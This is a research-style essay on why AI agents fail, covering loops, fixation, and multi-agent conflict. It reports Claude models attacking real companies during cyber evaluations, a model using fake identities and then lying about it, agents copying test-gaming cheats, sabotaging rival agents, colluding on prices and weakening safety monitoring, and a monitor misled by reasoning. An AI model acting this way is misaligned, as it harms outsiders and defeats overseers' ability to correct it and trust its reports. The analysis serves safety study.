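A long run also reveals little about getting stuck if nothing in it changes. *MerchantBench* (2026), a test in which agents run an online store for 365 simulated days, criticizes earlier business simulations for this. If customers want the same goods all year, an agent that repeats a decent routine from January to December will look coherent. Only a shift in demand can show whether it notices that the routine has stopped working. *YC-Bench* (2026), in which agents run a startup for a year, adds another difficulty by letting the model see only the last 20 turns. An agent that doesn't write down which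 clients are out to harm it will repeat the same costly mistake with them.

### Loops

The simplest way for an agent to get stuck is to repeat the same action. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, counted an agent as stuck if it made three identical tool calls in a row. They gave seven models four tasks, with a limit of ten turns. One model, Llama-3.1, looped on the only harmless task, calculating an average profit from a file. In their example, the agent found the right answer in its first few turns and then kept recalculating it until the turns ran out. Loops were more common when the task was an ethical dilemma or a malicious request, and GPT-4o looped on all of those tasks.

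This is a tiny pilot with old models, and most of the figures come from a single run each. Yu and colleagues take the loops as a sign that the software around the agent doesn't check for progress. That is plausible, since any programmer can write a rule that stops an agent after three identical calls.

The rule counts identical calls, so it would miss most of what went wrong with the vending machines. Claude 3.5 Haiku decided that a supplier had taken its money without delivering, and it emailed the supplier every day with new threats, first giving 30 days' notice of legal action and eventually one second's. No two emails were the same, but they all relied on the same wrong explanation. The goods had arrived, but Haiku had checked its inventory only once, before they came.

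### Acting correctly for the wrong world

In 1950 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about literal-minded machines, which can't tell whether the world is as their instructions assume. Sidney Dekker and David Woods use this idea to explain the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

The aircraft had a new automatic system, MCAS, that pushed the nose down if it was too high. MCAS relied on a single sensor. When that sensor failed, it indicated a steep climb while the aircraft was flying normally, so MCAS pushed the nose down, which would have been right in a steep climb. If MCAS stopped, it could start again five seconds later. Before the first crash, pilots did not know that the system existed.

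Dekker and Woods call such automation wrong, strong and silent. MCAS was wrong about the world, had the authority to overpower the crew, and gave them little idea of what it was doing. Dekker and Woods add that it was difficult to redirect. In the second crash, the crew switched off the electric trim but couldn't move the controls by hand against the force of the air. They had to switch the power back on, which also reactivated MCAS.

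Unlike MCAS, which acted silently on one sensor reading, an agent built on a language model usually has far more evidence about its surroundings and writes out its reasoning. One would expect both differences to help.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered real organizations' systems during tests of hacking ability. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January. In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional company's machine. The instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

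| Model | What it made of the outside systems | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Called them part of a simulated internet | The session timed out |
| An unreleased research model | Tested whether the internet was real and decided it was a replica | The model recognized a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognized a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
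| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Treated them as part of the exercise | The token budget ran out |

At first reading, the models acted on false information about their world. Anthropic initially gave roughly this explanation, that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew the explanation as too strong, because it rested only on what the models had written about their own beliefs.

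The main reason is an experiment on the evidence Mythos 5 saw. Anthropic showed each tool result from the run to a separate copy of the model, without the earlier record, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 clearly said the results were real at only 1% of its steps. It described them as part of the simulation at 72% and didn't address the question at 27%.

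The two figures are not fully comparable, because the copies had to answer a direct question, while the 1% counts only remarks the model made unprompted. Even so, the 72% is hard to dismiss. The model could recognize the evidence, but during its task it mostly interpreted it the opposite way. When outside security scanners reacted to something it had done, it described them as actors in the exercise. MCAS could not have made this mistake because it had no second source to misinterpret.

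The bias grew as the run went on. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it acknowledged the possibility up to 88% of the time. By step 250 of nearly 1,900, it did so about 15% of the time.

The research model was more careful. When its target machine shut down on schedule partway through the test, the model used about 50,000 tokens to investigate whether the internet it could reach was real. It labeled 31% of the evidence from that period as real, while a fresh copy of the model labeled 66% of it as real.

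Opus 4.7 was stuck on a different assumption, that it had permission. It had inferred this from the company's name, which was almost identical to the fictional one, and from being able to reach the company's website. It had already identified the company as real, so adding proof of that changed nothing. When Anthropic inserted a notice that access was prohibited, the share of replays in which the model took any action against the company fell from about 69% to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator brought it to zero. The model answered yes 75% of the time when asked whether it had authorization, but when asked who had granted it and whether it covered a real company's live system, it answered every time that it had none.

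The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, realized that the task was impossible, and ran a command to abort. The command failed because of another configuration mistake. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run and looked elsewhere between attempts.

### Why contrary evidence often fails

Better information does not always get an agent unstuck. Anthropic tested this by replaying a run from the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, with clearer signs added that the systems were real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%.

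Only an unmistakable statement worked. When the tool's output explicitly stated that the host was on the public internet, the model never continued by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

The timing of a reminder mattered as much as its content. Anthropic inserted a reminder, at different distances from the next harmful step, that only the systems named in the task were in scope.

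| Position of the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| Immediately before | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Three turns of the model's own activity cancelled more than half of the effect. Anthropic calls this momentum and saw the same pattern in the research model and Opus 4.7. This result suggests that a general instruction at the start of a long task will have little effect by step 500. It is also consistent with the FIRE experiment, in which specific instructions worked when software delivered them at the moment of the mistake.

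### Can a single agent escape fixation?

Fixation means holding on to a first explanation and continuing to investigate it without result. Hochstein discusses it in *Lots of AI SRE, no AI incident management*, a Surfing Complexity post on site reliability engineering (SRE) agents that diagnose failures in running software. Hochstein argues that because intelligent people often fixate, no individual agent will ever be free of the problem, and companies will need teams of responders, human or AI, who look at an incident from different angles. Sometimes one responder can break the fixation by asking how the others know that the cause is X and not Y.

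Experiments can test whether a stuck agent gets unstuck when it starts again, loses its record or hears another opinion, though they can't prove that it never will. Anthropic's replays are relevant to all three questions.

**Restarting** did little to help. When Anthropic replayed the research model's long investigation, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time. In the original run, the model had eventually recognized that the company was real and stopped. When replayed from that point, it stopped within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. If the chance of stopping were an independent 5.5% in every block of ten steps, the model would stop within 100 steps 43% of the time (1 − 0.945¹⁰). If the same cause kept it going from one block to the next, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth. Starting over from the beginning doesn't reliably help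 either. The Opus 4.7 incident consisted of four separate runs of the same test, and all four mistook the same company for the target.

Fresh context looks more promising, because the copies judged the evidence much better one piece at a time, but the result depends on what the fresh copy receives. During the Mythos 5 run, the software twice condensed the record to make room. After the first, the model's acknowledgment of possible real harm fell to almost nothing. After the second, it jumped to about 40% and then settled around 30%. A summary can carry the fixation forward or happen to drop it. To get a fresh judgment, the software should pass on the raw evidence without the conclusion.

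Getting a second opinion from another model helped unevenly. Anthropic gave other models each record up to the point just before a harmful step and checked how often they refrained from that step on the next turn.

| Model taking the next step | Mythos 5's run | Research model's run | Opus 4.7's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model that produced the run | 23% | Near 0% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | Near 0% | About 48% |
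| Claude Mythos 5.1 | About 85% | About 75% | About 82% |

In these examples, a different model was usually more willing to stop than the one that had got into the situation. But Opus 5 always held back in one run and almost never in another, so an engineer couldn't rely on it as a reviewer. The examples also cover only single steps continuing another model's record. A model that works for hours on its own record may become less willing to stop.

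A monitor can also pick up an agent's fixation by reading its reasoning. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, a Claude model that looks for dangerous behavior, over the incident records. The monitor flagged about 50% of the steps without Mythos 5's written reasoning, but only about 1% with it, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Dekker and Woods complained about silent automation, but here the agent's explanation misled the monitor. Hiding the reasoning doesn't always work, though. In the research model's run, the actions alone looked innocent, and the monitor raised an alarm only because the model had written that it was causing harm.

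Hochstein's practical advice holds up better in these tests than the argument for it. The number of reviewers matters, but so does what each has read. The line between one agent and a team is also less clear for software than for people. If a program pauses every hour, opens an empty context window and asks the same model to judge the evidence from scratch, the setup could be called either one agent checking itself or two agents.

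### Offering a way out

A simpler remedy may be to let the agent stop. Anthropic changed the research model's instructions so that it could end the task without penalty if it gave a valid reason why the environment had failed. The model ended the task within four turns every time when it was replayed from the point where it found that its target was gone. When it was replayed from the point where it was debating whether the internet was real, it ended the task within ten turns 40% of the time. The model in the Opus 4.6 incident lacked this option because its abort command was broken.

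Training can make models more willing to accept failure. Anthropic built a few training tasks in which a legitimate obstacle made success impossible, and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It left these tasks out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and employees found that version more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake. In tests designed to provoke biased reasoning, scored from 1 to 10 with higher scores meaning more bias, Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1. A version trained on a wider set of these impossible tasks averaged 2.8.

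The newer models do better still, with averages of about 1.7 for Opus 5 and 1.6 for Mythos 5.1. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. An automated tester was trying to provoke these actions, so the rates in ordinary work should be much lower. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was fake. This result is hard to interpret because nobody can run the test against real companies to see whether the models would hold back.

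### An explanation or a new name?

The terms "decompensation" and "getting stuck" are useful if they predict which remedy will work. Otherwise they only rename what anyone can see, that an agent failed slowly or kept doing the wrong thing. An agent that is decompensating needs more reserve, or somebody to take over part of the load before the reserve is gone. An agent that is stuck needs a reason to reassess the situation, because more reserve just lets it keep doing the wrong thing for longer.

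Distinguishing exhaustion from other causes of failure can help predict which changes will improve an agent's performance. Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini five times the starting money, and it sold only slightly more, with so much variation between runs that the difference may be noise. Removing the daily fee didn't raise sales, because the agent then got stuck repeatedly waiting for the next day. If exhaustion had been the problem, both changes should have helped. Cutting the starting money to $100 did reduce sales sharply, so agents can fail for lack of resources, but that wasn't why the better-funded ones broke down.

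The patterns don't explain why a model's own record biases how it reads new evidence, or why Mythos 5 was worse than the models before and after it. Anthropic looked for the causes in training and found no single one. It suspects that models learn to assume they are in a simulation because so much of their training takes place in one, a cause that studies of fire crews would not have suggested.

The labels are also easy to apply after the fact. The record of what the research model did when its target disappeared fits both descriptions: it could have run out of legitimate options or been stuck on finishing the task. Researchers could settle such cases by copying a failing run at the same point, doubling the budget in one copy and, in another, replacing the agent's record with the task and the raw evidence. The agent was short of capacity if the larger budget lets it succeed, and stuck if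 the fresh record does. If neither change helps, the agent may be unable to do the task, in which case neither label explains the failure.

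## How do agents work at cross-purposes?

An agent that has plenty of capacity and revises its beliefs when the evidence changes can still take part in a failure if its work doesn't fit with the work of others. When units work at cross-purposes, examining them one at a time may reveal nothing wrong.

### A hospital short of beds

*Colliding Dilemmas*, by Stephens, Woods and colleagues, describes how hospital departments work at cross-purposes when beds are scarce. In one case, an intensive care unit delayed or refused patients from the emergency department until emergency staff had finished laboratory tests or intensive treatments. This protected the unit from overload, but the emergency department had to keep caring for critically ill patients, who tend to do worse when their transfer is late.

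The two departments are peers, so their conflict is horizontal. Such conflicts spread, because a department that loses capacity looks for it elsewhere. One emergency department moved admitted patients into the hallways of other wards without asking, although a study found that this didn't harm those patients. Others turned ambulances away, which added to the load on nearby emergency departments. Some units practice "bed hiding", keeping a reservation on a bed they don't need yet, which makes the hospital's bed shortage worse.

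A conflict is vertical if it is between levels of authority. The intensive care unit may have been reacting to a policy from above that required one nurse for every patient. The policy protected patients already in the unit at the expense of those waiting to get in, though the hospital's managers presumably wanted to protect both.

Agents can also work against their own long-term interests. *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that pick apples in a simulated orchard where fruit grows back only while some remains. Each apple benefits the agent that picks it, but if the agents pick them all, no more will grow for any of them.

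### When every agent retries

Suppose ten agents each make 8 calls a minute to a service that can handle 100. A brief fault loses some of the calls, and each agent responds by sending every request twice.

Before the fault: 10 × 8 = 80 calls a minute

After the fault: 10 × 16 = 160 calls a minute

The service can answer only 100 of the 160 calls. The original fault may last only a few seconds, but the overload keeps causing calls to fail, so every agent has a reason to keep sending duplicates.

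A test of one agent would not reveal the problem. If one agent doubles its calls, the total is 88. If two do, it is 96, and if three do, it is 104, which is over the limit.

One agent can't fix the problem by backing off, either. If the service answers a random 100 of the 160 calls, a request sent twice has about an 86% chance of getting at least one answer. If one agent went back to sending each request once, the total would fall to 152 calls, and only 66% of that agent's requests would get an answer. If all ten agents did the same, every request would succeed.

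Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a more extreme case. Agents managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. To get their jobs through, they started programs that contacted the system 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Agents built on the same model are especially prone to this because they tend to make the same choice at the same time. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate copies of a project the same name.

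### Two cases from older automation

Conflicts of this kind are older than language models. Late on October 19, 2025, Pacific time, a fault in Amazon Web Services (AWS) automation caused an outage that lasted into the next afternoon. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the fault to the programs that maintain the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan for directing traffic, and three others, the Enactors, apply the plans. The Enactors run independently in different locations so that if one fails, the others keep working.

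1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner went on producing newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The delayed Enactor, still relying on its first check, overwrote the new plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor ran its routine clean-up of old plans and deleted that one, although it was now in use.

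This removed every address for the service in that region and left the records in a state no Enactor could repair. Engineers had manually restored the records by 2:25 a.m.

The recovery then caused a retry overload. Software that manages AWS's physical servers had to renew its claim on a very large number of them. The renewals took so long that they timed out, and each timeout queued another attempt. The engineers had no established procedure for this. They limited incoming work and restarted selected machines, which cleared the queues.

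Later, new servers went into service before their network settings arrived, so automatic checks kept removing healthy equipment from service and putting it back. The extra checking overloaded the checking system, which triggered an automatic failover that removed more capacity. Engineers switched the failover off at 9:36 a.m.

In 2025, Rayo and colleagues re-analyzed 18 aviation incidents and accidents. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) lists their findings. Automated systems could counteract or overrule a crew's attempts to correct a worsening situation, and could hide faults or wrong settings in other automated systems. When one system compensated for another's fault, it could bring the aircraft into an unusual state that was even harder to recover from. Hidden links could also make backups fail together. The findings do not show how often these problems occur.

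In both cases people had to resolve the conflict. Flight crews reconfigured the automation, much as AWS's engineers did when they disabled the failover.

### Separate agents, shared code

AWS's delayed Enactor had no way to tell the others what it was about to do. Agents built on language models can send one another messages, but early systems still had coordination failures. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classified failures in more than 1,600 runs of seven multi-agent systems. It attributed 32.3% of the failures to misalignment between agents, such as one agent ignoring what another had told it, and 44.2% to the design of the system.

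That taxonomy is a useful starting point, but *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a developer can't use it to predict which failures a given design will produce. The paper also cites evidence that a single agent with the same tools often does as well as a team, at lower cost.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents in which each agent had to add a different feature to the same program. The agents could exchange messages at any time. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25% of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent adding both features. On a smaller set of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

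In many companies, agents don't know about one another, because different people assign their work. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tests this situation. In a simple example, one developer wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters, and another wants an option to sort it in descending order. Each agent rewrites the same line for its own developer, and combining the two versions breaks the program, although one line could do both.

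On clashing requests like these, a single Claude Opus 4.8 agent given both requests succeeded 62% of the time, while two agents working in parallel, unaware of each other, succeeded 16%. When parallel agents failed, each agent's half passed its own tests in 58% of cases, and only the combination failed. Mediratta and colleagues found a similar gap in success rates between single and parallel agents in the six other configurations they tested.

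Some newer models avoid collisions mostly by working on separate files. When Anthropic had teams of up to 80 agents build a game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of changes but merged few of them into the shared code. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but each agent largely kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and merged most of its changes.

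Changes to separate files can also conflict. In *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026), 47.3% of the conflicts in a selected sample were between changes to different files. Such conflicts can arise when two agents start from different versions of the code.

### How cheating spreads through a team

Agents can also damage a shared goal by imitating one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions prohibited writing code to fit specific tests and required the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task as specified. A cheating agent wrote code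 that returned the wrong answer the test expected, which got its work accepted but left the team with a faulty program.

Agents that worked alone cheated 7% of the time. Agents in teams of 4 or 16 could open a record of their teammates' code from the previous round. Software labeled code "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

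The teams didn't need a planted cheater to start cheating. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of the agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions stating that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Single agents that read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents that didn't read it cheated in 4 of 68.

Catching a cheat did not stop it from spreading. A reviewing model rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw one in the record also cheated. In another experiment, telling agents that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that the acceptance label may act as permission, and that the cheat gives agents a working method when every honest solution fails. Both explanations are probably true, since the same code spread much more with approval but still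 spread without it.

Agents that had seen a cheat accepted were also more likely to cheat on new work in the same conversation. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference almost disappeared (39% against 32%).

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbors, with no label marking any of it as approved. One planted agent cheated in every round. Where honest agents gave no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The experiments that changed only the record are strong evidence that cheating neighbors influenced agents. This comparison alone doesn't prove it, because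 Vaid controlled the behavior of only some of the neighbors. On the networks' second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

Warnings worked best before a cheat was approved. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, and 82% did if it was recorded as accepted.

Most of the experiments used a single model, GPT-5.6-luna, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Other models differed widely. When agents could see one accepted cheat, 86% of GPT-4.1 agents cheated, up from 9%, and 58% of GPT-5.6-terra agents did, up from 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. But the ranking may depend on the setting, since Vaid cites another experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

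### Common ground

Team members can avoid many conflicts if they have common ground, which is shared, current knowledge of who is doing what. In a Surfing Complexity post, Hochstein argues that AI tools for software incidents diagnose problems but don't coordinate the people and agents working on them. A human incident manager brings newcomers up to date and makes sure everyone knows which explanations the others are investigating. An agent can summarize the situation when asked, but the summary soon goes out of date. To do the manager's job, the agent would have to notice that responders were struggling and step in without being asked, which requires some idea of what each of them believes.

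Otherwise, according to a reader's comment below the post, one agent changes a setting, something else changes it back because nobody reported the first change, and the agent changes it again.

Sending more messages doesn't necessarily create common ground. Khatua and colleagues found that messages reduced clashes between edits but did not raise the success rate. In one failed task, two agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed the values their code should use. The researchers examined 50 failures and attributed 42% of them to agents that received a partner's plan but then worked as though the partner's code would not exist.

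The best models may be getting better at pooling what they know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision to make. The facts that all four knew pointed to the wrong option, and the decisive facts were spread among individual agents. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

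Few tools attempt this kind of coordination. In early 2026, Hochstein knew of none for incidents. A commenter from Vibranium Labs replied that the company was building one, but gave no results. For programming, *Before the Pull Request* (2026) describes grite, an open-source tool that lets agents claim tasks and see which ones others have claimed or finished. Woods proposes a display of what each software agent will do next, which could have shown that AWS's delayed Enactor was about to apply an old plan. Woods says custom examples exist, but no tools that work at scale.

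### Coordinators, records and concessions

Mediratta and colleagues compared several arrangements on the same tasks. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both developers. The last column shows the tokens used for clashing requests, relative to one agent doing both jobs.

| Arrangement | Clashing requests | Requests that must fit together | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent does both | 62% | 86% | 1.00 |
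| A coordinator delegates to two agents | 58% | 77% | 1.58 |
| Two agents take turns | 54% | 77% | 1.18 |
| Parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 1.17 |
| Parallel, with messages | 20% | 63% | 1.42 |
| Parallel, with messages and each other's request | 56% | 83% | 2.74 |

A coordinating agent recovered most of the lost performance, but somebody has to bring it every request. With thousands of developers, it would become a bottleneck and a single point of failure. Appointing a leader isn't enough either, since the resulting games were no better when Anthropic made one agent chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it.

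The last row of the table suggests that parallel agents mainly lack knowledge of what the other developer wants. A shared record can supply some of that knowledge. In tests of grite, the share of completed work that repeated a teammate's task fell from 78% to zero when agents could both claim tasks and see the state of everyone's work, but claims alone did not prevent the repetition.

Records can also cause conflict. When Mediratta and colleagues showed agents the history of earlier edits, the share of handoffs in which an agent overwrote its predecessor's work rose from 15% to 30%. The agents often compared those edits with their own request and took them for failed attempts to fulfill it. A record that explained the purpose of each change might prevent this. Vaid suggests labeling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, to keep a record from spreading cheats.

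**Giving up a local goal** can help everyone if the others also contribute. In one hospital that Stephens and colleagues describe, the emergency department gave up one of its five treatment areas to house admitted patients, and the inpatient services supplied the nurses. Emergency staff had fewer waiting patients to care for, and the wards avoided a rush for beds. The ten agents sharing the overloaded service could similarly agree to send at most 10 calls a minute each, which would keep the total within 100 calls a minute.

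Agents don't always make such concessions before doing damage. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of a model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, initially without knowing about the others. With every model tested, the agents began to sabotage one another, for example by disabling accounts and repeatedly shutting down rival programs. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its 120 runs, though sometimes only after one agent had locked the others out.

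When agents settle a conflict, the outcome may still not serve the people they work for. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents held a performance contest, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. One agent looked for performance measures that would seem neutral but favor its own language. In a separate pricing game, agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round, which helped the sellers at their customers' expense.

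In many of the successful truces, the agents cleaned up their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked a person to intervene. That person needs authority over all the conflicting orders, because if an agent asks only its own user, that user may repeat the order.

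## How far does an agent's work depart from its written instructions?

People mostly direct agents in writing, much as companies direct employees, and safety researchers have long known that employees' work differs from the instructions. Hollnagel and Clay-Williams use the term work-as-imagined for people's ideas of how they or others should work to get the intended results. Work-as-done is the work people actually do, with priorities that come from the job at hand. The two often differ, and the difference doesn't by itself make either one wrong.

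### Four versions of the same job

Both terms come from ergonomics. Hodges' Model's *Fallacies of Work as Imagined* (2019) quotes Steven Shorrock, a systems and design practitioner, who explains that early ergonomists saw a need to study both the work that procedures prescribe and the work that people do. Shorrock adds work-as-imagined and work-as-disclosed, and finds that the four overlap only partly. *Types of Work, an Explainer* also lists work-as-reported, which here means a worker's or an agent's account of a job. In the invented examples below, a runbook is a step-by-step procedure for a routine job or a known fault.

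| Variety | Giving medicine on a ward | The retailer's database agent |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined | A manager believes that nurses scan every patient's wristband first | The engineer believes that the agent tests every backup |
| Prescribed | The written medication procedure | The agent's instructions, access policy and runbook |
| Done | A nurse with a broken scanner asks for the patient's name and date of birth | The agent tests one backup and skips the rest |
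| Reported | The chart shows the dose and the time | The summary reads "backups verified" |

The manager and the engineer are both mistaken about the work, and neither could find out from the chart or the summary.

### Why people depart from procedure

No procedure can cover every situation, so sooner or later a nurse meets one that it leaves out. Rules can also conflict. If one rule requires a scan before every dose and another requires pain relief within 30 minutes, a nurse with a broken scanner has to break one of them. Nurses are often short of time too, and one with eight patients may be unable to finish every check before the next round begins. Shorrock (2017), in *The archetypes of human work*, calls the resulting adjustments, compromises and workarounds "the messy reality". They are hard to write into a procedure, and insiders can come to see them as normal.

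Workers can show how much a system depends on these adjustments by withdrawing them. In a work-to-rule, a form of industrial action, employees do only what the rules require. In July 1968 the US air traffic controllers' union, PATCO, told its members to keep strictly to the official separation between aircraft, and long delays followed.

Resilience engineers conclude that most departures from written instructions make a system work, and Safety-II rests on the same reasoning. The 1968 delays support that conclusion about output. They don't show that the usual spacing was safe, and PATCO named its campaign Operation Air Safety. A shortcut can succeed thousands of times and still use up a safety margin that someone will later need.

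### An agent's log and its summary

An agent's prescribed work includes its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer or customer places in the context window before any request. It also includes the policies and runbooks that the agent can read. All of these have gaps and conflicts, as a hospital's procedures do. For example, the retailer's runbook might require the agent to test every backup and to finish by 6 a.m., which is impossible when the tests run slowly.

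The log of the agent's actions is the closest thing to its work-as-done, and it is much better evidence than investigators of human work usually have. Shorrock (2020) points out in *Proxies for work-as-done* that people rely on proxies for work in practically every attempt to understand or change it. A hospital has no record of everything a nurse did on a shift, but software can record every call an agent makes. Even a complete log, though, may show that the agent sent an email but not what the customer did about it.

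The log's length is a bigger problem. If the agent makes 2,000 calls in a night and the engineer spends 15 seconds on each, reading the log takes more than eight hours. The engineer will probably read the summary instead, which is work-as-reported.

Software can narrow the search by picking out deletions, permission changes and messages to outsiders. If 30 of the 2,000 calls fall into these groups, the engineer can check them in under eight minutes. But this filter would not reveal the skipped backup tests, because a skipped step produces no call. To find those, the software has to compare the log with the runbook.

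### How often agents break the rules

Most estimates of how often agents break stated policy come from tests designed to provoke violations. *Workerville* (Luo et al.) tested six models on 210 workplace tasks, each with a built-in risk. The agents interacted with a simulated user and other agents, and had a memory of earlier work and access to resources such as secrets, funds and approval records. A judging model, guided by human-labeled examples, checked for three kinds of departure: unauthorized disclosure of information, destructive operations, and poor performance of the assigned work.

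When the user, the other agents and the memory were all neutral, the agents made at least one of these departures in 26.7% of runs. Rates ranged from 12.9% for Tencent's HY-3 to 33.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rate should be lower for ordinary tasks, because most contain no such trap.

The researchers then changed one influence at a time from protective to adverse. For example, teammates presented shortcuts as normal instead of warning against them.

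| Influence changed | Rise in the share of unsafe runs |
|---|---|
| The user | 42.7 points |
| The other agents | 39.8 points |
| The agent's memory | 33.5 points |

The adverse user demanded immediate progress and asked the agent to act before getting approval, disclose restricted material or run risky operations, so an agent that complied broke a policy by following an instruction. Part of the 42.7-point rise for this user therefore reflects how agents choose between conflicting instructions. A system prompt that doesn't rank its instructions leaves that choice to the model.

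Agents disclosed information without authorization in 16.5% of the relevant runs with no adverse influence, 60.1% with two, and 50.3% with all three. Luo and colleagues suspect that a third adverse influence adds little pressure and may conflict with the others, but their experiment doesn't test this.

In other experiments, some of Vaid's agents cheated even though their instructions prohibited it, and some agents in Bai and colleagues' hospital scenarios went beyond their assigned roles. When coding agents make false claims, they mostly overstate their success, so people who rely on their reports will tend to think the work went better than it did.

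None of these experiments measures how often agents depart from their instructions in everyday use. To estimate that rate, researchers would need to compare a random sample of real logs, each with the instructions in force at the time.

### Telling adaptation from gaming and overreach

A simple count of departures puts a harmless improvement in the same category as a deleted database. Four questions help to distinguish them:

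- **Whose purpose did it serve?** An agent games a goal if it satisfies the measure of success but defeats the purpose behind it.
- Did someone with the authority to do so permit it? Having access to a system is not the same as having permission to change it.
- Did the agent disclose it, without being asked and early enough for somebody to object?
- Can anyone reverse it, including its effects on outsiders?

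A departure can be acceptable on some of these questions but not on others. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database exceeded its authority, but it was trying to finish its task, so it wasn't gaming a goal. The cheating agents in Vaid's experiments wrote code that defeated the purpose of the program, but they used only their ordinary tools, and anyone could have replaced the code.

To count as useful adaptation, a departure from instructions must have an acceptable purpose and be permitted. People can check both if the agent discloses what it did, and a mistaken judgment does less damage if the action can be reversed. Purpose is the hardest of these to judge, because an agent's account of its own reasons may be unreliable. An assessor can instead ask whether the person who set the task would still have wanted the result after seeing how the agent got it.

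The registration agent in Bai and colleagues' study did fairly well by this test when it told a patient with a bleeding hand to keep pressing on the bandage. The advice served the patient, the agent stated it openly in its plan, and a nurse could have corrected it within minutes. It is doubtful whether the agent was permitted to give the advice, since it had a clerk's role. A hospital could settle this by allowing the agent to give basic first-aid advice as long as it also calls a nurse.

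A much clearer failure occurred in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The institute gave one of Anthropic's Claude Mythos models a cybersecurity challenge with its guardrails against hacking removed. According to an opinion column in Newsday, when normal methods failed, the model researched the maintainers of a real open-source project, created fake identities and posed as software developers to win their trust, then tried to insert malicious code. The testers noticed and shut the test down. Semafor adds that the model lied to people by calling its conduct an innocent mistake.

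The institute had asked for hacking, so attacking the intended target would have been within the instructions. It had not asked for a campaign against strangers, and it described the activity toward real people as "unsanctioned". The model also hid what it was doing, and that deception, unlike the code, could not be undone. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave, Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive". That rule still applied after the hacking guardrails were removed, so the case also shows how far a model's conduct can depart from the most general instructions its developer has written.

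In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. No routine instruction grants that permission, and weaker monitoring makes later departures harder to detect.

### Should an agent fail before it bends a rule?

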